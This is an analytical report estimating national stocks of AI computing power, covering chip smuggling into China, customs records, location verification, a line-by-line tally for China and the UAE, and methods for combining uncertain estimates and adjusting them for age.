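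Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for single cards. Applying these averages to all the listings gave an estimated total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and listings show what is for sale at one moment rather than how many chips entered the country over a year.

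Forecasts of smuggling have not been very accurate. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave a 50 percent chance that, if smugglers made a concerted effort, they would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year is 11 times that number.

The importance of smuggling also depends on what it is compared with. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 6 percent of the inference capacity and 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024. Epoch AI's figure of a third is higher mainly because Epoch measures rated 8-bit speed, includes 2025, and estimates more smuggled computing power in both years.

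### Customs and shipment records

Trade statistics provide evidence independent of indictments and interviews with sellers. The main example is a $3.2 billion mismatch that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade for 2024 and 2025.

At about $34,000 per chip, the average value of Megaspeed's imports, the unmatched $3.2 billion would represent 95,000 chips. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and at $60,000 each the total would be 53,000. Even if all the servers contained restricted AI chips, as both figures assume, the gap would cover 11 to 20 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips. The rest would have had to come through other countries or without a customs declaration in China.

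The gap therefore supports the claim of large-scale smuggling but doesn't confirm the estimate of 660,000. It should not be added to that estimate, because both may include servers from the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases.

Records of individual shipments account for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, an average of about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips, or 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's total.

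C4ADS writes that its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Smugglers are unlikely to name a restricted chip on a customs form. The documents are good evidence of routes and buyers but almost useless for estimating how many chips are moved.

They could still help measure the detection rate. If an analyst checked the 50 shipments and found that ten belonged to cases prosecutors or journalists had already described, the detection rate for shipments of that kind would be about 20 percent. This estimate is valid only if the two sources are independent, and large schemes could have a different rate.

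### Megaspeed and the official inquiries

Megaspeed is the most important case for the estimate because its 50,000 unaccounted-for chips have the widest range of possible outcomes. The company imported 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion in total, but Nvidia's catalogue of its sites accounts for only about 86,000. The rest could have been in China, in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit.

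Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). In November 2026, the company announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). A credible audit could resolve much of the uncertainty about this case.

US officials have published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation but no count of chips. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed together. On 23 November, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, Commerce added Megaspeed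 and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them US technology. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say that diversion occurred.

Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware. Indonesian police searched the company's local unit earlier in 2026 and found server racks that appeared to be still packed, but no GPUs, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The article's source, an unnamed Indonesian official, said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware probably went to Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it continued to China. This account is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's catalogue, which would place 63 percent of the imports at Megaspeed's sites.

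There is also physical evidence from China. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte traced a 72-GPU Blackwell system found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. This system shows that chips reached China through Malaysia, but it contains only about 180 H100e.

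An indictment of 8 December 2026 raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some chips twice. Epoch AI treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because they appeared to involve different companies and suppliers. The Justice Department has since added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case. It alleges that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and helped coordinate the shipment of the servers to China (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the allegations.

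If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were among those in the Supermicro case, the known cases would total 171,000 H100e instead of 282,000. With the middle values used above, the diversion estimate would fall by about 180,000. But the 136,000 GPUs may not include any from the servers that Shao allegedly ordered. In that case the two counts don't overlap, and the indictment makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips also went to China, which would raise the estimate.

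### What location verification could add

Estimates of smuggling are uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many diverted chips go undetected. Location verification, which is any method that confirms where a chip is after export, could let analysts measure part of what they now have to guess. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues examined five approaches: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and one type of geolocation met all four criteria.

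This type measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

**maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a busy network can also cause delays.

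The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than this method. But Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

A random sample would be enough for estimates of national stocks. Suppose companies had exported 2 million chips to a group of countries and inspectors tried to verify 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If the inspectors could not find 5 percent of the sample, the estimate would be about 100,000 missing chips, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 27,000. That is far more precise than any existing estimate of smuggling. However, the estimate would include any missing chips that were in storage or switched off, and it would not establish which country the chips were in.

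The method would also do little to locate the chips that smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025, since their owners have no reason to cooperate. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification. Meanwhile, new licensing rules may improve the records for some of the main smuggling routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. It exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. The resulting data would help officials, but outside analysts would benefit only if the government published totals.

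### Moving smuggled chips between countries

Chip makers' sales figures already include the chips that smugglers later bring to China. An analyst who adds a smuggled chip to China's stock must therefore subtract it from the stock of the country where it was first counted, or the national totals will exceed the number of chips sold.

Some smuggled chips may already be in China's total. Suppose that 8,000 H100s enter Malaysia legally and then go to China. If the analyst calculates each country's stock as imports minus exports, the necessary correction depends on which customs offices recorded the second journey:

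| Who recorded the second journey | Malaysia's stock before correction | China's stock before correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 8,000 | 0 | Move 8,000 from Malaysia to China |
| China only | 8,000 | 8,000 | Subtract 8,000 from Malaysia |
| Both countries | 0 | 8,000 | None |

Adding 8,000 smuggled chips to China's total would be correct only in the first case. In the other two, it would count the same chips twice, making the total 16,000 instead of 8,000.

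The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian statistics is an example of the second case. If the unmatched $3.2 billion of servers all contained smuggled AI chips, Chinese import data would already include 53,000 to 95,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate, or about 75,000 to 135,000 H100e at that estimate's average of 1.4 H100e per chip. An analyst who estimates China's stock from its customs data should subtract that amount from the 660,000 and add only the rest. An analyst who starts from Nvidia's official sales to China can add all 660,000, because those sales exclude smuggled chips.

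Deciding which countries to subtract the chips from is harder. The 72 Blackwells that Gigabyte traced would come off Malaysia's total. Megaspeed's missing chips might come off Malaysia's or Indonesia's, and some of the servers in the Supermicro case might come off the US total, since the charges include smuggling goods out of the United States. Countries other than the United States and China together received about 18 percent of the world's computing power. If all 660,000 H100e were first counted in those countries' totals, their combined stock would be nearly a fifth smaller than estimated from import data.

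## Combining the sources: China and the United Arab Emirates worked through

To estimate a country's stock, an analyst adds separate estimates of sources such as legal imports, domestic chips and smuggled chips, each with its own error. At the end of 2025, China had about 2.0 million H100e on its territory, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.0 million. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had perhaps 20,000, although companies and governments had announced enough capacity there for millions.

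### China, line by line

Nvidia's official sales are the best-documented line. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1,495,000 H20s, which convert to 38,000, 116,000 and 224,000 H100e. Chinese customers also bought an estimated 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100s before the export controls of October 2022. The table lists 589,000 A100s for the first nine months of that year, and 15 percent of them would be 88,000 chips, or 28,000 H100e. The four products total 406,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's median of 400,000 for official Nvidia sales to China.

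AMD designed the MI308X for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese buyers bought 32,500 of them, or 22,000 H100e. The market research firm IDC counts 160,000 AMD chips in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. If all of those were MI308Xs, they would equal 106,000 H100e. That is probably too many. At the similar MI300X's price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, they would have cost $1.6 to $2.4 billion, whereas AMD put the yearly cost of losing its MI308 exports at $1.5 to $1.8 billion.

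Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, or 710,000 in total. Its intervals for the two years add up to 580,000 to 860,000, which is too narrow to cover the disagreement among analysts. Adding the *Financial Times*' count of 910Bs for 2024 to Bernstein's estimate for 2025 gives a lower end of 500,000, which still doesn't account for the US Commerce Department's much lower figure for 2025.

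Cambricon sold about 135,000 Siyuan 590s in the two years. They equal 35,000 H100e at the usual rating and 47,000 at the highest published rating.

ChinaTalk also counts eight smaller Chinese chip makers that Epoch AI's sales data omit. The largest is T-Head, the chip company of the e-commerce group Alibaba, with 470,000 chips, but these are weak and add only 70,500 H100e. Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chip maker Hygon add about 26,000 H100e each, and the eight together add 160,000. Some of these counts stop in mid-2025 and others may include early 2026, so the table allows for an error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

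| Line | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, bought in 2022 | 28,000 | 19,000–37,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 38,000 | 29,000–50,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 224,000 | 177,000–283,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 22,000 | 10,000–106,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | 710,000 | 500,000–860,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 35,000 | 33,000–47,000 |
| Smaller Chinese makers | 160,000 | 107,000–240,000 |
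| **Legal or domestic** | **1.33 million** | **1.1–1.5 million** |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| **All chips in China** | **1.99 million** | **1.6–3.0 million** |

Without the smaller makers, the totals would be 1.2 million H100e of legal or domestic chips and 1.8 million with smuggled chips included. China's industry ministry reported capacity for the same date that equals about 1.6 million H100e, if the ministry's figure counts 16-bit operations. That is between the totals with and without smuggled chips.

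The totals do not subtract worn-out chips. Removing all the A100s and A800s, the oldest chips, would lower the total by only 66,000 H100e, or 3 percent.

### The range on China's total

Adding up all the lower ends and all the upper ends gives a range of 1.3 to 3.4 million, which is too wide unless every line is too high or too low at the same time. That is unlikely because most of these errors have different causes. A mistake about Huawei's production, for example, has little to do with a mistake about smuggling.

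For independent errors, a common approximation is to square the distance from each central estimate to its lower end, add the squares and take the square root. For all nine lines, this gives about 430,000. The same calculation with the upper ends gives about 960,000, so the range is 1.6 to 3.0 million.

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from smuggling. If analysts knew that exactly 660,000 H100e had been smuggled, the range for the total would shrink to between 1.8 and 2.2 million. If they knew everything except the number smuggled, the range would still be 1.6 to 2.9 million. Better data on Nvidia's official sales would therefore hardly improve the estimate.

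### A rival count of 2.8 million

ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This is higher than the table's 1.99 million mainly because it includes about 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Without those, ChinaTalk's count is 1.82 million, within 10 percent of the table's. ChinaTalk counts about 208,000 fewer H100e of smuggled chips and, because it goes back to 2020, 34,000 more H100e of A100s.

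The remote-access line is the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known project, the largest being a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. It then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered projects.

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only afterwards. Their agreement is encouraging, but its closeness is mostly luck, because if both estimates were as uncertain as the first, they would fall within 5 percent of each other only about one time in ten. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right within an order of magnitude.

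### Why China's share is 5, 10 or 15 percent

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ threefold, but most of the difference comes from what they count:

| Published share | What it counts | Date | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% (Epoch AI, by owner) | Chips that Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | Excluded |
| About 10% (Epoch AI, by location) | Chips that went to China or were made there | Since 2022 | Included where customs recorded them |
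| 15% (Pilz and colleagues) | Listed clusters in China | March 2025 | Included only if in a listed cluster |

Adding the missing items one at a time reconciles the first two shares. Including Cambricon and the smaller Chinese makers brings the world total to about 20.7 million H100e. Smuggled chips are already in that total because they are part of Nvidia's sales.

| Chips counted as China's | H100e | Share of world total |
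|---|---|---|
| Official Nvidia and AMD sales, and Huawei | 1.14 million | 5.5% |
| Plus Cambricon and smaller makers | 1.33 million | 6.4% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.99 million | 9.6% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 3.02 million | 14.6% |

The first row matches Epoch AI's figure of just over 5 percent, and the third is close to the 10 percent figure by location. Counting by owner instead of location makes little difference to the chips in the first three rows, because most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China.

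The last row is close to the 15 percent that Pilz and colleagues found, but this is a coincidence. Their figure covers clusters inside China and leaves out chips rented abroad.

Part of the gap between 15 and 10 percent comes from the date. By the end of March 2025, official Nvidia sales and Huawei had supplied China with about 690,000 H100e, or 7.4 percent of the world total of about 9.3 million. By the end of the year, the share from these two sources had fallen to 5.4 percent, because H20 sales nearly stopped while American companies bought large numbers of Blackwells. Adding the chips smuggled in 2024 raises the March share to about 9 percent, and adding Cambricon, the smaller makers and early 2025 smuggling would bring it to 10 or 11 percent.

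Uneven coverage can explain the rest. If China's true share was 10 percent, a list that covered Chinese clusters 1.6 times as completely as clusters elsewhere would show 15 percent. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their coverage was between 10 and 20 percent, so a difference of that size between China and elsewhere is quite possible.

### Where the sources really disagree

The largest difference that remains after matching definitions and dates concerns Huawei. If the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips in 2025 covered everything Huawei made, China's total would be about 380,000 to 460,000 H100e lower.

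IDC's count of Nvidia chips is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. IDC reports 2.2 million Nvidia cards and 812,000 Huawei chips. The count appears to be for 2025, since the Huawei number almost equals Epoch AI's estimate for that year. But Epoch AI estimates only about 533,000 H20s for 2025, plus 280,000 smuggled chips of all types. The other 1.4 million cards cannot all be H20s, because 2.2 million H20s at $10,000 each would have cost $22 billion, and China imported less than $18 billion worth in the chip's whole history up to the ban. IDC probably includes cheaper cards that Epoch AI leaves out. If the extra 1.4 million cards were as fast as an H20 on average, they would add about 210,000 H100e, or a tenth of China's total.

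The 10 percent share by location may also conflict with the industry ministry's figures. If the share covers chips delivered through June 2026, the world total is about 30 to 34 million H100e, so China would have had 3.0 to 3.4 million. That is 1.0 to 1.4 million more than the 2.0 million estimated for the end of 2025. The ministry's figures imply an increase of only about 650,000 over those six months, assuming steady growth between March and September. Counting the H200s stored in Hong Kong as Chinese could close most of the gap, if they had arrived by June. The estimate for the end of 2025 also has a wide range, so China may have had more than 2.0 million by then.

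By contrast, ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100e and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 are compatible, since each lies well inside the other's interval. A single indictment can change such an estimate. After prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project on the same site, and planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. These announcements account for most of the 23 million H100e that one ranking gave the country in 2025.

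Converting the power to chips already lowers that total considerably. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 864 H100e per megawatt of IT power in March 2026. At a PUE of 1.2, that is 720 H100e per megawatt of facility power, so 5 gigawatts would support 3.6 million H100e, compared with the 20 million in Epoch AI's old cluster list.

Export licences give a far lower figure. The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to the UAE since 2023, so the licences limit how many can legally arrive. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Microsoft said that month that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country. It had also received licences in September for the equivalent of another 60,400, which it would ship as GB300s.

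| Stage | Amount | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Announced: whole campus, with chips of 2030 | 5 GW | 20 million |
| Announced: whole campus, at Abilene's ratio | 5 GW | 3.6 million |
| Announced: Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 720,000 |
| Planned for 2026: first phase | 200 MW | 144,000 |
| Licensed: G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 |
| Licensed: Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 19,000 |
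| Delivered: Microsoft, by November 2025 | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 6,800 |

The highest figure is nearly 3,000 times the lowest. The rows also overlap, because Stargate UAE is part of the campus and G42's licensed chips may go into its buildings. Adding the rows would count the same capacity several times.

The estimate for the end of 2025 counts only delivered chips. Microsoft's 6,800 H100e are the most certain part of it. All, some or none of the 19,000 licensed in September may have arrived by December, so 10,000 is a reasonable middle value. G42 had only about six weeks to use its licence and probably received few chips, if any. Other owners, including those that bought chips before the licence requirement, might have another 5,000 H100e, but this is a guess. The total is about 20,000 H100e, with a plausible range of 8,000 to 55,000. The upper end allows for a tenth of G42's licensed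 chips and 20,000 H100e with other owners.

Electricity figures for the same date would have been a poor substitute. The chips that Microsoft described needed only about 12 megawatts of facility power if they were all H100s, or about 22 if they were all A100s, which is less than half a percent of the announced 5 gigawatts. Satellite images are more useful for the next stage, because they can show whether the first 200-megawatt phase has its cooling equipment and generators. Filling that phase would multiply the country's stock by about eight.

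Customs records are a weaker check because Dubai re-exports many of the goods it imports, but they do rule out the largest figures. By the end of 2025, all countries other than the United States and China had together received about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, or some 3.7 million H100e. The ranking's figure of 23 million is about six times that total.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

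Many estimates multiply several uncertain numbers, such as a site's power and its chips per megawatt. Suppose that each of these could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The result could be wrong by a factor of 2.25 if both errors pointed the same way, but independent errors often cancel in part. Analysts combine them on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition:

**combined factor = exp(√(ln²(first factor) + ln²(second factor)))**

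Two factors of 1.5 combine to give 1.77. The largest factor has the most influence because the formula squares the logarithms. Factors of 2 and 1.2, for example, combine to give 2.05, hardly more than 2 alone.

The formula can also be used backwards to find which input adds the most uncertainty. The interval for Huawei's Horinger campus, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, is a factor of about 2 in either direction. IT power accounts for a factor of about 1.5. If the errors are independent, the remaining inputs, mainly the chip types and the share of racks in use, must account for about 1.7. Identifying the chips would therefore narrow the interval more than measuring the cooling equipment better.

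### Adding up 25 sites

A total across many sites can be much more accurate than the individual site estimates, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose 25 data centers have an estimated 40,000 H100e each, or a million in total. Each estimate has a 90% interval of about 27,000 to 60,000, a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some sites will be larger than estimated and others smaller. With 25 sites, the percentage error of the total is about a fifth of the error for a single site, because it falls with the square root of the number of sites. The 90% interval for the total is 0.95 to 1.12 million, which is slightly off-center because a site can exceed its estimate by more than it can fall short.

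Now suppose the analyst knows each site's power exactly but uses the same uncertain number of chips per megawatt for all of them. If that number is 1.5 times too high, every site's estimate is 1.5 times too high, and the errors don't cancel in the total. The interval for the total is 0.67 million to 1.5 million chips, proportionally as wide as the interval for one site.

Most real estimates lie between these cases. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of a total for *n* equal sites is approximately

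**variance of total = variance of one site × (common share + (1 − common share) ÷ *n*)**

The common share is the part of the variance that comes from assumptions shared by all sites. The table applies the formula to the 25 sites:

| Errors at each site | 90% interval for the total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.95–1.12 million |
| Half of the variance common | 0.76–1.36 million |
| All common | 0.67–1.50 million |

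When sites share half of the variance, adding more of them barely reduces the uncertainty. A total for 100 sites would still be uncertain by a factor of 1.33, compared with 1.34 for 25 sites. Checking the shared assumption at one or two well-documented sites would help far more.

Such a check exists for American sites with Nvidia chips. Applying Abilene's ratio to the 850 megawatts that CoreWeave had at the end of 2025 gives 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on CoreWeave's disclosures and Nvidia's sales mix, is 781,000, about 6 percent higher. The shared error can be much larger for Huawei sites. Epoch AI cut its estimate for the Wuhu campus by 45 percent when it revised its chip assumptions. The same mistake at 25 Huawei campuses would have made their total 1.8 times the correct figure.

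Shared errors also occur in sales data. Epoch AI uses similar prices for the H20 in every quarter, so an error in the price probably affects every quarter. The range of 177,000 to 283,000 H100e for all H20s is therefore safer than the interval of about 204,000 to 249,000 that would result if the quarterly errors were independent.

ChinaTalk's total has the opposite problem. Its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which matches the sums of the lower and upper ends of its four categories, treats all the errors as shared. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The right range is probably in between, since the estimates for smuggling and remote access both depend on how much activity journalists and investigators have missed.

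### Comparing two countries

Dividing one total by another can cancel an error that widens the ranges of both. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* makes this point about companies, and it also holds for countries. If one country has 13 percent of all Nvidia compute, another has 9 percent, and the world total is between 10.9 and 17.0 million H100e, then the first country has 1.4 to 2.2 million and the second has 1.0 to 1.5 million. These ranges overlap, but the first country has 1.44 times as much as the second whatever the world total is.

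The same thing happens with estimates from power. Suppose two countries' totals are each uncertain by a factor of 1.2 because of power and 1.5 because of chips per megawatt, or 1.56 combined. If both countries use the same Nvidia chips, the error in chips per megawatt cancels, and their ratio is uncertain by a factor of only 1.29. If one uses Nvidia chips and the other Huawei chips, their errors in chips per megawatt may be unrelated. If so, the errors don't cancel, and the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.88, more than either total.

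Treating different chips as alike can also bias the ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 476 per megawatt, which is 55 percent of Abilene's figure. If these two sites are representative, comparing American and Chinese capacity in megawatts alone would make China's computing power look nearly twice as large relative to America's as it is.

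The ratio between the United States and China is therefore almost as uncertain as the estimate for China. If the United States had 72 percent of the world total, its share of the compute delivered since 2022, it had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 7.5 times as many as China. China's range alone means the ratio could be anywhere from about five to nine. Huawei and smuggled chips make up more than two-thirds of China's total, and errors in those estimates are mostly unrelated to errors in the American total, so few of them cancel out in the ratio. If Epoch AI's model set Nvidia's prices 10 percent too high, correcting them would add about 11 percent to most of the American stock but only about 2 percent to China's, through its official purchases.

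## How quickly an estimate goes out of date

The estimate that China had 2.0 million H100e is for 31 December 2025. By December 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had probably grown about 2.5-fold since that date. The current stock can therefore fall outside an estimate's stated range just because the estimate is old.

### Growth of the stock and growth of sales

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power, and they do not all measure the same thing:

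| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3× | January 2026 |
| World stock | 2025 | about 3× | May 2026 |
| Newly installed computing power | 2025 compared with 2024 | 2.7× | May 2026 |
| Computing power sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | October 2026 |
| Computing capacity | One year | 2.6× | November 2026 |

Epoch AI describes the 3.3× as the growth of total available capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales. If sales grew at a constant rate for many years, the stock would grow at the same rate, but sales growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts their growth since 2024 at about 2.5× a year.

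The 3.3× growth estimate also has a wide 90% interval, from 2.7× to 4.1×, and it depends on whether the analyst includes the incomplete quarters at either end of the data. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's sales table of late January 2026 gives 3.4× with those quarters and 3.9× without them. Some of that growth comes from makers being added to the table. AMD, Huawei and Amazon first appear in early 2024 and account for a quarter of the computing power sold in those three months, although their share of production is less than 10 percent according to Epoch AI's notes. With only Nvidia and Google, the 3.9× falls to about 3.6×.

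Growth in the stock slows later than growth in sales. The stock of Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's data grew 3.6-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the whole stock tripled in 2025. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from the 4.5 million H100e of late 2025, the stock will reach about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. That would be 2.6 times the level of a year earlier, which matches the latest growth rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a list of its findings. For updating an old figure in late 2026, 2.6× is a better annual growth rate to use than 3.3×.

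### The ageing rule

If a stock grows by a factor *g* each year, a figure that is *t* years old shows only part of today's total:

**old figure ÷ today's total = *g*^(−*t*)**

If the stock triples each year, it grows by a factor of √3, or 1.73, in six months. A six-month-old figure is therefore 58 percent of today's total, or 42 percent too low. A year-old figure is a third of today's total, or 67 percent too low.

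| Growth per year | Three months old | Six months old | A year old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16% too low | 29% too low | 50% too low |
| 2.6× | 21% too low | 38% too low | 62% too low |
| 3× | 24% too low | 42% too low | 67% too low |
| 3.3× | 26% too low | 45% too low | 70% too low |

An early world total fits the rule. On 8 January 2026 Epoch AI published a figure of more than 15 million H100e, as The Decoder reported. The Nvidia and Broadcom accounts then available to Epoch AI ended in late October and early November 2025. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of December at about 20 million, so the first figure was about 25 percent too low when it was published. The rule gives a shortfall of 24 percent for a three-month-old figure if the stock triples each year. The match is partly luck, because "more than 15 million" is imprecise and Epoch AI revised some of its inputs between the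 two estimates.

Analysts can also use the rule in the other direction and multiply an old figure by *g*^*t* to update it, but this adds the uncertainty of the growth rate. With the interval of 2.7× to 4.1× per year, the multiplier is 1.6 to 2.0 for a six-month-old figure and 2.7 to 4.1 for a year-old one. After a year, the upper result is 1.5 times the lower one.

The rule also works better for a large total than for its parts. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter of 2026, from about 1 million to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

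### Why shares age more slowly

A country's share of the world total changes only if the country's stock grows at a different rate from the world's:

**new share = old share × (growth of the country's stock ÷ growth of the world's stock)**

The American share of computing power has been fairly steady. It was 68 or 69 percent of the computing power delivered from 2022 to 2025, and 72 percent once the first half of 2026 is included. Over those six months the American total rose by roughly 50 to 75 percent, while the share rose by only three or four percentage points (about 5 percent).

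China's share went out of date much faster. Between March and December 2025, China's supply from Nvidia's official sales and Huawei grew 1.6-fold while the world total grew 2.2-fold, so its share from these two sources fell from 7.4 to 5.4 percent. By December, the March figure for China's share was 37 percent too high, almost as large an error as in the March figure for its total supply from these sources, which was 38 percent too low.

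A share can move this quickly because recent deliveries make up most of a fast-growing stock. If the world's stock triples in a year, a country that starts with 10 percent of it and receives 5 percent of the additions ends the year with 6.7 percent. If it receives none of the additions, it ends with 3.3 percent.

Export restrictions are the most obvious cause of such a change, but in a small country a single project can also cause one. The United Arab Emirates had about 0.1 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Filling the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by the end of 2026 would roughly triple that share, even after accounting for growth in the world total.

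### How old the data are

Each kind of source describes a different date. Some sources describe the past, while others describe chips that have yet to arrive:

| Source | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly accounts | Sales table of late January 2026, with Nvidia's sales to 26 October 2025 | 3 months behind |
| Customs records | Chip imports explorer of 27 October 2026, with results for the first half of the year | 4 months behind |
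| Electricity statistics | Berkeley Lab's 2026 report, with estimates for 2024 | At least a year behind |
| Court cases and sanctions | Megaspeed, which US officials began investigating in 2024 and put on the Entity List in November 2026 | About two years behind |
| Cluster lists | The list of March 2025 | Grows until someone updates the list |
| Satellite images | Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Epoch AI expected chips to run five to nine months after the roofs were complete | Months ahead |
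| Permits and filings | A finished building at Horinger, with a filing in September 2026 and operation expected in December | 3 months ahead |

These are single cases, and the delays vary. Accounts are most out of date just before a company reports its next quarter. When Epoch AI published its growth rate of 2.5× on 29 October 2026, Nvidia's newest accounts ended in July, so they included no sales of its Rubin chips, which it had recently started shipping. Court cases have the longest delay, which affects the detection rate in estimates of smuggling. Few cases from the latest year are public yet, so a low number of known cases does not mean that smuggling has fallen.

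A report that combines these sources mixes figures from different dates, even if the report itself has a single date. Suppose a country has 3 million H100e today, in three equal parts that each triple every year. An analyst takes the first part from accounts that are three months old, the second from customs records that are six months old, and the third from a smuggling estimate that is a year old. The analyst's figures are then 760,000, 580,000 and 330,000 H100e, for a total of 1.67 million, which is 44 percent too low. Smuggled chips also appear to be 20 percent of the stock when they are really a third.

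The solution is to bring every part of the estimate to the same date before adding them. For China, that date is the end of 2025, when Epoch AI's smuggling estimate ends. Newer sales figures for Nvidia or Huawei would improve a later total only if the analyst also projected the smuggling estimate forward and disclosed the projection.

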